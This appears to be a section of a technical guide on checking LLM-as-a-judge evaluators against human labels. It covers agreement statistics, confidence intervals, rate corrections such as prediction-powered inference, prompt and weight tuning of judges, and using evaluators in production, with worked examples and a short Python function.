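Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested how 24 models behave in conversations that pressure them to lie, manipulate or break rules. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the results on a scale of 1 to 5. To check its ratings, five people rated each of 50 conversations on the same scale. Pairs of human raters were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, and the judge was within one point of the average human score on 84% of conversations. By that measure, the judge seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

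Being within one point on a five-point scale is a loose standard, though. The researchers picked 42 of the 50 conversations from those the judge scored 3, 4 or 5, so a person who gave everything a 4 would also have come within one point of the judge on 84% of them. The correlation of 0.84 between human and judge scores is better evidence, since a constant score wouldn't correlate with anything. When Petrova and Burden sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, people and the judge agreed 70% of the time.

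The raters and the judge also marked which criteria each conversation met. Compared with the human majority, the judge's marks had an F1 of 0.69 on the pass criteria, which describe good behaviour, but only 0.11 on the fail criteria, which describe specific faults. Petrova and Burden suggest that the cause may be ambiguous criteria, differences in how people and the judge read behaviour, or the rating screen. The judge had scored only eight of the conversations 1 or 2, so the 0.11 is probably based on few faults.

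Even so, a developer who validated only the overall scores would have trusted this judge's list of faults too. That matters whenever someone uses the list to decide what to fix. If a judge fails a product description for its tone when people objected to an invented quotation, the verdict is right but the developer will rewrite the wrong part of the prompt. A confusion matrix for each criterion would show the judge's mistake.

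### How much a few labels can show

Coverage depends only on the bad outputs, so its precision depends on how many of those the sample contains. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of true values that fit the result, calculated by a method that includes the true value in about 95% of samples. Arawjo recommends the *Wilson interval* for pass-or-fail results from small samples. These are the intervals for an evaluator that catches 80% of the bad outputs in the sample:

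| Bad outputs caught | 95% Wilson interval for coverage | Outputs to label if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 50 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 200 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 500 |
| 160 of 200 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 2,000 |

With only five bad outputs in the labelled set, the developer can't tell an evaluator that misses most failures from one that catches nearly all of them. Fifty bad outputs give a usable estimate, but if only 10% of outputs are bad, the developer has to label about 500 to find that many.

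This code calculates the figures from the four counts in a confusion matrix:

```python
from math import sqrt

def wilson(k, n, z=1.96):
    p = k / n
    middle = p + z**2 / (2 * n)
    spread = z * sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n + z**2 / (4 * n**2))
    scale = 1 + z**2 / n
    return (middle - spread) / scale, (middle + spread) / scale

def check(caught, missed, wrongly_failed, passed):
    bad, good = caught + missed, wrongly_failed + passed
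    n, fails = bad + good, caught + wrongly_failed
    agree = (caught + passed) / n
    chance = (bad * fails + good * (n - fails)) / n**2
    return {"coverage": (caught / bad, wilson(caught, bad)),
            "FFR": (wrongly_failed / good, wilson(wrongly_failed, good)),
            "kappa": (agree - chance) / (1 - chance)}
```

For the product task, `check(36, 13, 20, 31)` gives a coverage of 0.73 (interval 0.60 to 0.84) and an FFR of 0.39 (interval 0.27 to 0.53).

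Published advice on the number of labels varies widely, partly because the labels serve different purposes. Google suggests 30 to 50 for tuning a judge, followed by a "final exam" of 20 that the developer hasn't used before. That is enough to detect severe overfitting. But if the judge agrees with people on 17 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from 64% to 95%, so 20 labels are too few to confirm that it meets an 85% target.

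Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each prompt or model being compared, and sets a minimum of 15. These labels are used to correct an average score, which takes less data than estimating coverage for a rare failure. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval for a corrected pass rate to less than 0.1. This example is favourable because the corrected rate is close to zero and the interval can't extend below zero. With the same judge and an observed pass rate of 70%, their formula gives a width of about 0.17 for 200 labels.

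Google also suggests *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the labelled outputs, with repeats allowed, to see how much the score varies. This can reveal that a score depends on a few cases, but it measures uncertainty poorly with so few labels. If a judge caught all ten bad outputs in a sample, every resample containing a bad output would also show a coverage of 1, although the Wilson interval goes down to 0.72. In Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. In one test with 20 items and eight prompts, 95% intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time.

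### Two ways to overestimate an evaluator

A non-random sample can make an evaluator look better than it is, as in the earlier example of EvalGen's alternating policy. Developers can still label extra outputs of one type if they weight the results afterwards, and this helps when failures are rare.

Suppose an evaluator fails 1,000 of 10,000 descriptions. The developer labels 100 of the descriptions it failed and 100 of those it passed, and finds 60 bad ones in the first group and two in the second. Dividing 60 by 62 gives a coverage of 0.97, but each label in the second group stands for 90 descriptions and each label in the first for only ten:

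| Evaluator's verdict | Descriptions | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Pass | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |

The weighted coverage is 600 / 780 ≈ 0.77. The same correction lowers the FFR from 40/138 ≈ 0.29 to 400/9,220 ≈ 0.04. The coverage estimate is rough because it depends on just two bad descriptions found among 100. The Wilson interval for that share is 0.5% to 7%, and this uncertainty alone means coverage could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.92.

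A judge's score is also too high if it comes from the same grades used to choose that judge from several candidates. Suppose a developer has ten candidate judges that each catch half of all bad outputs, and tests them on five bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one judge will catch at least four. The best judge's coverage will average 0.83 on those five outputs but 0.5 on new ones. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

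EvalGen's report card has this bias too, since it shows results on the same grades that EvalGen used for selection. Rewording a judge's prompt ten times and keeping the best version introduces the same bias as choosing the best of ten evaluators. Testing on unused labels removes the bias, provided the developer chooses the evaluator before seeing the results.

### Correcting an observed failure rate

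After the test, the developer may want to use the evaluator to estimate how many outputs are bad in a large batch. The share it fails isn't the answer, because it misses some bad outputs and wrongly fails some good ones. If *x* is the true share of bad outputs, the evaluator fails coverage × *x* of the batch correctly and FFR × (1 − *x*) wrongly:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{coverage} \times x + \text{FFR} \times (1 - x)$$

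Solving for *x* gives:

$$x = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FFR}}{\text{coverage} - \text{FFR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. On the product task, with 49% of descriptions bad, a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39, the first formula gives an observed failure rate of 0.557. The second turns this back into the true rate:

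$$x = \frac{0.557 - 0.39}{0.73 - 0.39} = \frac{0.167}{0.34} \approx 0.49$$

The corrected rate is bound to be right in this example because all the figures come from the same 100 descriptions. On a new batch, the formula would magnify any error in the figures because it divides by J, which is 0.34 here. If the observed rate rose from 0.557 to 0.60, the corrected rate would rise from 0.49 to 0.62, an increase about three times as large. If the true FFR were 0.34 or 0.44 instead of 0.39, the corrected rate would be 0.56 or 0.40, respectively. For the medical assertions, errors in the observed rate would grow more than fourfold.

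A confidence interval therefore has to account for the uncertainty in coverage and the FFR. Suppose the product assertions failed 56% of 10,000 new descriptions, and the developer had only the original 100 labels to estimate the assertions' error rates. Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of 22% to 77% for the share of bad descriptions. Using only the 100 human labels, 49 of which marked a description as bad, gives 39% to 59%, so adding 10,000 verdicts from an evaluator this weak makes the estimate less precise.

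The correction works better with a more accurate evaluator. Unlike the old human labels alone, it still works if the new batch contains more bad descriptions than the old one, as long as coverage and the FFR haven't changed. That is a strong condition, since the judge may miss more complaints if the new prompt makes them subtler. A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 can be a sign that the old error rates no longer apply, though a small sample can also produce one.

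### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) estimates the average human label for a whole batch from a few human labels and a judge's verdicts on everything. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++. In terms of failures, it is:

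$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \, (\text{judge rate}_{\text{all}} - \text{judge rate}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose a developer labels 100 descriptions drawn at random from a batch of 10,000 and calls 49% of them bad. The evaluator fails 56% of the same 100 and 60% of the whole batch, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the batch. The estimate of the share of bad descriptions in the batch should therefore be higher than 49%. If λ (lambda) is 1, it goes up by the full four points, to 53%.

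PPI++ sets λ according to how well the evaluator's verdicts track the human labels. For the product assertions, λ would be about 0.35, giving an estimate of 50%, compared with 62% from the Rogan–Gladen correction for the same observed rate. As an evaluator gets worse, λ approaches 0 and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes less stable.

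The benefit depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With $N_{\text{lab}}$ labels in a batch of $N$ outputs, the estimate is about as precise as one from this many human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2 (1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

For the product assertions, ρ² is 0.12, so 100 labels give the precision of about 113. With a ρ² of 0.4 they would give the precision of about 166, and with 0.6, about 246. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a judge to estimate an average if ρ² is below 0.2. Both EvalGen sets fall below 0.2, though they might still be useful for filtering individual outputs.

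PPI requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the batch the developer wants to measure. It also treats the human labels as correct, so it can't fix mistakes in them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a similar design in which a judge rates every output and people rate some of them. The design assigns more human ratings to types of output where the judge's ratings are harder to predict. A shop could do this by labelling a larger share of the descriptions based on negative reviews, then weighting the results as in the earlier example.

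### Comparing two prompts or models

A weak evaluator makes real differences look smaller. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that the observed difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J, if the judge's error rates are the same for both. With the product assertions, a new prompt that cut bad descriptions from 49% to 39% would lower the observed failure rate by only 3.4 points, from 55.7% to 52.3%.

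If a judge's error rates differ between two models, the comparison can favor the wrong one. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

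High agreement with people doesn't prevent false findings either. Arawjo describes an experiment with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had scored the four topics about equally. Six LLM judges also scored the essays, and their scores were averaged. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages agreed "substantially" with people, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. Yet a standard statistical test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges were slightly too generous on one topic and slightly too harsh on another, and with hundreds of scores even a small bias looks significant. After a PPI correction using the human labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

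The same could happen to a developer who shortens a prompt and uses a judge that prefers long outputs to compare the results. The developer can label at least 30 outputs from each version, preferably for the same inputs, and use the labels to correct the comparison. Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, makes this correction from a spreadsheet of results.

### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for reporting judge results. Together with the steps above, they suggest including:

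- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings
- how the developer sampled the outputs, and whether anyone used them for tuning
- who labelled them, how well the labellers agreed, and how the developer combined their labels
- the confusion matrix, with coverage, the FFR and J, and an interval for each
- whether any failure rate is raw or corrected, and which correction was used
- for a comparison, separate error rates for each prompt or model.

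One sentence is enough to report the main result: "In a random test sample of 200 descriptions, the assertions caught 34 of 40 bad ones (0.85, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.93) and wrongly failed 16 of 160 good ones (0.10, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.16)."

Studies should also report anything that weakens their results. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer useful help without being asked, reports that its human raters were crowd workers, not experts, and that excluding one of them under a rule set in advance raised the judge's kappa from 0.48 to 0.50. It did not calculate kappa for each model because some subgroups had only about four items.

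### When people disagree

All these measures treat the human labels as correct, but a few labelling mistakes can make a good evaluator look poor. Suppose 20 of 200 outputs are actually bad and a labeller gets 5% of the labels wrong, calling one bad output good and nine good ones bad. The labeller has then marked 28 outputs as bad, 19 of them correctly. A perfect evaluator would fail only the 20 bad outputs, including those 19, so its measured coverage would be 19/28 ≈ 0.68.

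A second labeller helps to find such errors. Both people should label at least part of the sample independently, and the developer should calculate their kappa before the labellers discuss anything. The labellers can then discuss the outputs they disagreed on, or ask a third person to decide, which is called *adjudication*. The developer should also keep the original labels, because the final ones don't show which cases were difficult.

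A reviewer who rechecks the human labels should see a random selection of outputs where the evaluator and the labels agreed, as well as the disagreements, without knowing which verdict came from the evaluator. If the reviewer rechecks only the disagreements, any label that changes will then match the evaluator, so measured agreement can rise but not fall.

Agreement between people also provides a baseline for the judge's agreement with them. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model had held its position or given in to a user's arguments. On 30 conversations that two people both labelled, the kappa between them was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Most of the disagreements were about partial concessions, so defining those more clearly would probably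 help more than changing the judge.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test for deciding whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. For each annotator, the test compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining annotators. If the judge does better in at least half of these comparisons, the test supports replacing the annotators with the judge. The same people must label every item.

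*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the group drops meaningfully. About 100 items are often enough. But passing either test shows only that the judge is about as good as the people it was compared with. If those people labelled carelessly or misunderstood the criterion, a poor judge could still pass.

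Careful labellers sometimes disagree because more than one label is defensible. One person may read "no more leaking bottles" as a selling point, while another reads it as a reminder that bottles leak. Choi and colleagues point out that a single agreement figure can hide this kind of disagreement. If three of five people call that description good and a judge fails it, scoring against the majority label counts the judge as wrong, just as it would if all five had called it good.

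With enough labels, a developer can compare the judge with the distribution of human answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses reasoning questions with 100 human labels each, and its reference is the share of people who chose each answer. Few developers can collect that many, but three to five labels on each difficult output will identify most of the evenly split cases. The developer can then report coverage and the FFR on the outputs where people clearly agreed, and list the split cases separately until someone clarifies the criterion.

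## Improving a judge from human corrections

Suppose the positivity judge disagrees with the human labels on 30 of the 100 product descriptions set aside for tuning. Some disagreements come from problems with the label, the criterion or the information the judge received. Tuning the judge to fit those would make it worse, so the developer shouldn't treat all 30 as corrections.

### Sorting the disagreements

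| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A labeller skimmed the text and missed "some buyers find the strap stiff" | The label |
| Unclear criterion | Labellers disagree about "no more leaking bottles" | The criterion, and the labels it affects |
| Missing context | The judge fails a safety warning because nobody told it that the shop must print one | The information in the judge's prompt |
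| Judge error | The judge reads "you won't be disappointed" as a complaint | The judge |

To find out why a judge disagrees with a human label, the developer can give a second person exactly what the judge received and ask for a verdict. If that person can't decide, context is missing. If the original labeller withdraws the label after hearing the second person's reason, the label was wrong. If the two people still disagree, the criterion probably allows two readings. If they agree on the same information and the judge still differs, the judge made an error.

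The pattern of disagreements between a judge and the human labels also helps show whether careless labelling is the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that careless labels should produce errors in both directions, mostly on items where people disagree. On one set of essays, 99.5% of a judge's errors were scores below the human label, which careless labelling can't explain.

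Unclear criteria can make two different labels defensible for the same case. In one example from *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a court had criticised an earlier decision and had also not followed it. The model gave the first label, while the reference label was the second. A person has to settle such cases. Asking a model to clarify the wording isn't enough, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

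A few missing rules may explain most of the disagreements between a judge and a person. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared the two on 521 citation fields and found 102 disagreements, 66 of which fit two patterns. In one, the judge treated the identifiers of a paper's preprint and published version as a mismatch, while the person recognised them as versions of the same work.

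Adding context needs testing too, because it can make a judge worse. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) used judges to rate whether generated sentences matched the facts supplied, some of which were deliberately false or fictional. Telling one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which kind of facts it had been given lowered its agreement with human labels (weighted kappa) from 0.592 to 0.499.

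Suppose that sorting resolves ten of the 30 disagreements about product descriptions. The other 20 are judge errors, and the developer can choose from five kinds of correction. All of them need separate test labels as well as the labels for tuning:

| Method | Labels for tuning | Access to the model | What a person can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | Enough to show a pattern, often 20 to 50 | Any API | The whole written standard |
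| Adding graded examples | From about 10 | Any API | The examples, but not what the judge infers from them |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | From about 25, preferably more | Any API, with many calls | The final prompt |
| Statistical model on the judge's scores | About 100 to 500, sometimes thousands | Any API for most versions | The scores, and their weights if the model is simple |
| Tuning the model's inputs or weights | Often thousands | The model's weights | The training labels and the results |

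### Rewriting the prompt by hand

If the judge keeps mistaking selling points for complaints, the developer can add a rule that a problem the product prevents is not a complaint. The rule is in plain language, so anyone can question it later.

The judge should at least get the same instructions as the people it has to match. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop et al., 2026) tested four small open models as judges of a shopping chatbot. With a short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B gave mostly 1s and 2s for toxicity, where 5 means harmless, while people mostly gave 4s and 5s. Replacing the rubric with the annotators' full guideline raised its agreement with people from −0.398 to 0.757 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The guideline helped all four models on toxicity but had mixed effects on bias and personalisation.

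LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing LLM pipelines, has had a tool for this kind of editing since July 2025. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) describes four steps: choose criteria, select representative outputs, grade them, and rewrite the judge's prompt while comparing its scores with the grades. The tool can sort the outputs to show where the judge and the grades disagree, and it saves a baseline for comparing versions of the prompt.

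LangSmith calls its measure of agreement an "alignment score", but the announcement gives no formula, so it may differ from EvalGen's. The announcement also gives no figures for how much judges improve and doesn't mention setting aside some grades for a final test, so developers need to do that themselves.

### Adding corrected cases as examples

When a distinction is easier to show than to describe, a developer can put a few graded outputs in the judge's prompt, ideally with a reason for each grade. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 graded samples as a pool of examples and kept ten for evaluation. The judge's average agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, though ten samples are too few to be sure of a gain that small.

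The examples given to a judge can also come from the input it is evaluating. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave judges human annotations of other responses to the same input, which brought their judgments closer to the researchers' own labels on 30 test items. This method requires annotations for every input, so it suits a fixed test set better than live traffic.

The mix of grades matters, as Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found by changing the four examples given to a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The judge graded the same 200 answers to questions about videos each time. People accepted 56.5% of the answers:

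| Examples | Answers the judge accepted | Coverage | FFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 0.24 | 0.06 |

When most of its examples were accepted answers, the judge accepted three quarters of the bad answers. On a second dataset, its acceptance rate was 19.5 percentage points above the human rate. Using mostly rejected examples did not make the judge similarly too strict. The coverage and false failure rate (FFR) are calculated from the paper's error counts.

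Only one set of examples had mostly acceptances, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, corrections are likely to be lopsided. If a judge is too strict, every correction is an output it should have passed, and filling the prompt with those could make the judge too lenient. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging results over several sets.

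*InstaJudge* (Jang and Silavong, 2025) reports good results from a different rule, which keeps the distribution of labels the same when sampling examples. If 90% of a pipeline's outputs are good, that would mean nine good examples for every bad one. A developer with such a pipeline should test both approaches.

### Rules and examples in MLflow

MLflow, an open-source toolkit for developing AI systems, has a method called MemAlign that combines general guidelines with examples. According to MLflow, a model reads people's comments on the judge's verdicts and extracts guidelines, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language." MemAlign also stores examples, especially ones the judge got wrong. For each new output, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most relevant examples. A developer can read both, but to understand a particular verdict, they have to check which examples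 MemAlign retrieved.

Databricks, which created MLflow, used MemAlign on one of its own judges that was "too 'polite'" compared with people using the same rubric.

Databricks' customer guide, *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, sets a minimum of ten graded runs of the pipeline, recommends 50 to 100, and suggests that at least 30% of the examples be negative. It says this process improves agreement with people "by 30 to 50 percent" but gives no dataset, starting level or test method. For a judge that starts at 50% agreement, that could mean a rise to 65–75% if the increase is relative, or to 80–100% if it is in percentage points. An earlier version of the guide, *Align judges with humans*, made the same claim when MLflow used a different default method, so the figure can't be read as a measurement of MemAlign.

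The guide's code compares the old and new judges on test cases but reports only raw agreement. In the suggested workflow, experts review and correct the judge's assessments. This collects corrections quickly but doesn't produce blind test labels.

### Automatic prompt optimisation

An optimiser tries many versions of the judge's prompt and keeps the one whose grades best match the tuning labels. MLflow offers two optimisers, SIMBA and GEPA. MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* calls for at least ten graded runs and strongly recommends including the reasons for the grades.

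*AlignEval* (Yan, 2024) describes a free web app in which optimisation is the last step of a longer process. Users first grade outputs as pass or fail without writing any criteria, whereas LangSmith's steps start with the criteria. After 20 grades, users can write a criterion and run a judge, though Yan suggests waiting until they have 50 to 100. Yan argues that people who write criteria before reading outputs ask for things that rarely matter or that the model can't yet do.

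Once users have labelled 50 outputs, they can start AlignEval's optimiser, which splits the labelled outputs in half. It tries new prompts on one half and tests the best one on the other. In Yan's example, the F1 score rose from 0.571 to 0.722 on the tuning half and was 0.727 on the test half. The similar final scores are a good sign, but with about 25 outputs in each half, a single changed verdict can move F1 by several points. Yan warns that scores on the two halves sometimes differ widely.

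Optimisers still need a source of correct answers. *AutoRefine* (2026), which tunes judges of code, uses workflow outcomes instead of human grades. A second model explains each label or withholds it. This avoids the need for human labelling, but an outcome may depend on things other than quality, and the researchers have not yet independently audited the labels.

An optimised prompt is readable, but it may contain rules that nobody decided on, so the developer should read it and remove any they can't justify. An optimised prompt may also be less effective than other ways of using the same feedback, as when Attune beat prompts optimised with GEPA.

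### Fitting a statistical model to the scores

A judge can rank outputs sensibly and still score them all too high. A developer can correct for this without changing the judge by fitting a small model that predicts the human grade from the judge's score. For a pass/fail assertion, this can be as simple as asking the judge for a score from 1 to 5 and using the human labels to choose the pass mark. This correction can't help if the judge gives every output the same score.

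Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also use the judge's written explanation. They convert it into a list of numbers, φ(e), and combine that with the judge's score, b:

$$\text{predicted human score} = c + w\,b + \theta^\top \phi(e)$$

Fitting sets c, w and θ to bring the predictions close to the human scores, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. If w is 1 and c and θ are 0, the formula returns the judge's original score.

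The researchers fitted this model with 859 labels on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. The mean squared error of a judge called Prometheus fell from 6.346 to 2.626, but the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores also fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.292. The reported error and correlation imply that giving every summary the average human score would produce a mean squared error of about 2.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the scale, and little came from better distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

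According to the preprint, these models can outperform fine-tuning the judge. The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), claims they consistently beat the original judges on the measures they optimise and are "competitive" with a fine-tuning method called TRACT.

*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the statistical model more inputs. In one call, a judge scores an output on several qualities, such as accuracy and coherence, and a small model learns from human labels how to combine the scores. On 1,600 rated summaries, correcting only the overall score cut the typical error from 1.46 to 0.52 but left the rank correlation at 0.60. Using all the scores raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the error to 0.42. On pairs of chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 78% to 86%.

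Kola and colleagues say that SAJA typically needs 100 to 500 labels, depending on the task. With 20% of the training labels, it nearly matched its full performance on the summaries, but its AUC on the chatbot pairs was 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. That 20% was about 420 pairs if the full amount was the whole training set. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, also report that SAJA's F1 score was 5.71% higher than that of a GEPA-optimised prompt on about 1,000 private examples, but they withhold further details, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

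Other studies similarly suggest that the best correction method depends on the number of human labels. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling the judge's scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 labelled items, and putting human-rated examples in the prompt worked better. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends a simple linear correction with about 100 labels, but finds that a more flexible model is better with 1,500.

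The gain over a good prompt may be small. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared writing six qualities into the judge's rubric with fitting weights to the judge's scores for the same qualities. Fitted weights did better by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points, using a median of 2,131 training pairs per data source. Weights like these are easy to inspect, but it may be hard to tell why a particular weight has the value it does.

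### Tuning the model's inputs or weights

Developers who run an open model themselves can train it to imitate human grades through full fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. *TRACT* (Chiang and Lee, 2025), for example, adapts this training to numerical scores by accounting for how far a prediction is from the correct number.

*Soft prompt tuning* learns a short series of vectors to place before the written prompt, without changing the model's weights. The model processes the vectors like words, but they don't correspond to readable words. Janusko and colleagues trained 32 such vectors for each combination of model and quality being judged in their chatbot study. They trained on 9,615 chatbot responses, each graded by three people, and tested the judges on another 1,941.

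Tuning improved all four models' agreement with people on bias, toxicity and personalisation, compared with using the short rubric alone. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B beat two larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three. But the commercial models received only the short rubric, not the full guideline that had helped Qwen so much on toxicity. The researchers also trained each soft prompt from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test set, which makes the main results look somewhat too good.

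When the researchers trained and ran Qwen 3.5 9B without any written rubric, it agreed with people at least as well as before. This makes auditing difficult, because a developer could read and approve the rubric in a tuned judge's prompt while the judge followed a different standard learned from the labels.

### When agreement rises only on the tuning labels

Any of these methods can fit the tuning labels too closely. Suppose the developer of the positivity judge writes two new versions of its prompt. Version 2 adds the general rule about problems the product prevents. Version 3 adds six narrow rules to catch six complaints that the judge missed, such as "fail any description that calls a strap firm". The tuning set has 20 bad and 80 good descriptions, and the test set has 40 bad and 160 good. To see where the gains came from, the developer runs all three versions on the test set at the end:

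| Version | Tuning coverage | Tuning FFR | Tuning agreement | Test coverage | Test FFR | Test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original | 12/20 = 0.60 | 12/80 = 0.15 | 80% | 24/40 = 0.60 | 24/160 = 0.15 | 80% |
| 2: general rule | 12/20 = 0.60 | 4/80 = 0.05 | 88% | 24/40 = 0.60 | 10/160 = 0.06 | 87% |
| 3: six narrow rules | 18/20 = 0.90 | 4/80 = 0.05 | 94% | 25/40 = 0.63 | 18/160 = 0.11 | 83.5% |

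The general rule works almost as well on new descriptions as on those used for tuning. The narrow rules catch six more bad descriptions in the tuning set but only one more in the test set. They also wrongly fail eight more good descriptions in the test set, because a feature such as a firm strap can be a fault in one product and a selling point in another.

Kochelka and colleagues report what looks like a case of overfitting. They repeatedly revised a judge's prompt using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and 540 labelled sentences, then tested the final prompt on 108 others. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on the tuning labels and 0.350 on the test labels. The test sentences don't seem to have been harder, because other models using the same prompt did about as well on both sets (Kimi K3, for example, scored 0.712 and 0.711).

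Changing the model therefore probably helped more than further work on the prompt would have. It also changed the study's conclusion. DeepSeek's scores suggested that false input facts made the generated sentences less faithful by 0.177 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was 0.049 with Kimi's scores.

### Tuning to a standard people have left

Test labels can't reveal every problem with a tuned judge. If people graded the tuning and test outputs in the same round, both sets of labels reflect the standard they had at the time, which may already have changed because of criteria drift.

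Suppose the pipeline that extracts entities from tweets is held to the strict rule that every entity must be a proper noun. People call 75% of its outputs good. Another 15% are bad only because of one common noun, and the remaining 10% have other faults. A judge tuned to these labels gets 95% of each group right. The developer then decides that one common noun is acceptable, so 90% of outputs are now good. The judge still rejects nearly all of the 15%, so its FFR rises from 5% to 20%, although it would still be 5% if measured against the old test labels.

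How hard it is to replace an old grading rule depends on the method. In a handwritten prompt, the developer can change one sentence. With examples, they have to find and regrade every case that reflects the old rule, and with MemAlign they also have to check the extracted guidelines. A statistical model has to be refitted to new grades, and may need new scores from the judge if the old ones don't measure what now matters. With a soft prompt, nobody can find the old rule among the learned vectors, so the developer has to correct the training labels and retrain it.

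Janusko and colleagues suggest retraining judges periodically as requirements change. But their method learns from annotators' average grades, whether or not those grades followed the written guideline. If the annotators were too lenient about one kind of insult, the judge would learn to be too.

Before tuning, a developer can regrade a few outputs with the old grades hidden, as described earlier, to see whether the tuning labels are out of date.

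## Using the evaluators in production and deciding when to grade again

A developer can use a tested evaluator to block bad outputs before users see them, or to grade a sample afterwards for a report. EvalGen's participants wanted both. Shankar and colleagues report that some hoped to run assertions on every output before it reached a user, while one wanted a daily email with results for a sample of that day's outputs. The two uses make different demands:

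| | Blocking | Reporting on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High, because every missed fault reaches a user | Can be moderate if the developer corrects the observed failure rate, as described earlier |
| False failure rate (FFR) | Low, because each false failure delays or withholds a good output | Can be moderate for estimating a rate, but must be low if people read every flag |
| Cost | One evaluation per output, plus a new output for each failure | One evaluation per sampled output |
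| Delay | Adds to the user's wait | A few hours rarely matter |

Suppose a shop uses EvalGen's product assertions to block bad descriptions. In the comparison with SPADE, these assertions had a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39. Each time a description fails, the model writes another. If 5% of descriptions are bad and each attempt is independent, the assertions reject 41% of attempts, so the model writes about 1.7 descriptions for each one published. The share of bad descriptions falls from 5% to 2.3%. With the same coverage and an FFR of 0.04, the model would write fewer than 1.1 descriptions for each one published, and 1.5% of published descriptions would be bad.

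Most code assertions are fast enough to block live responses, but a judge makes the user wait for another model call. MagicSchool AI runs its 21 judges offline and leaves live messages to a separate moderation system. Rohlfs and colleagues say the judges' flags help the team decide what to fix and whether to launch a product. Repeating a judge up to five times adds few model calls, because MagicSchool stops at the first pass and most cases pass on the first run.

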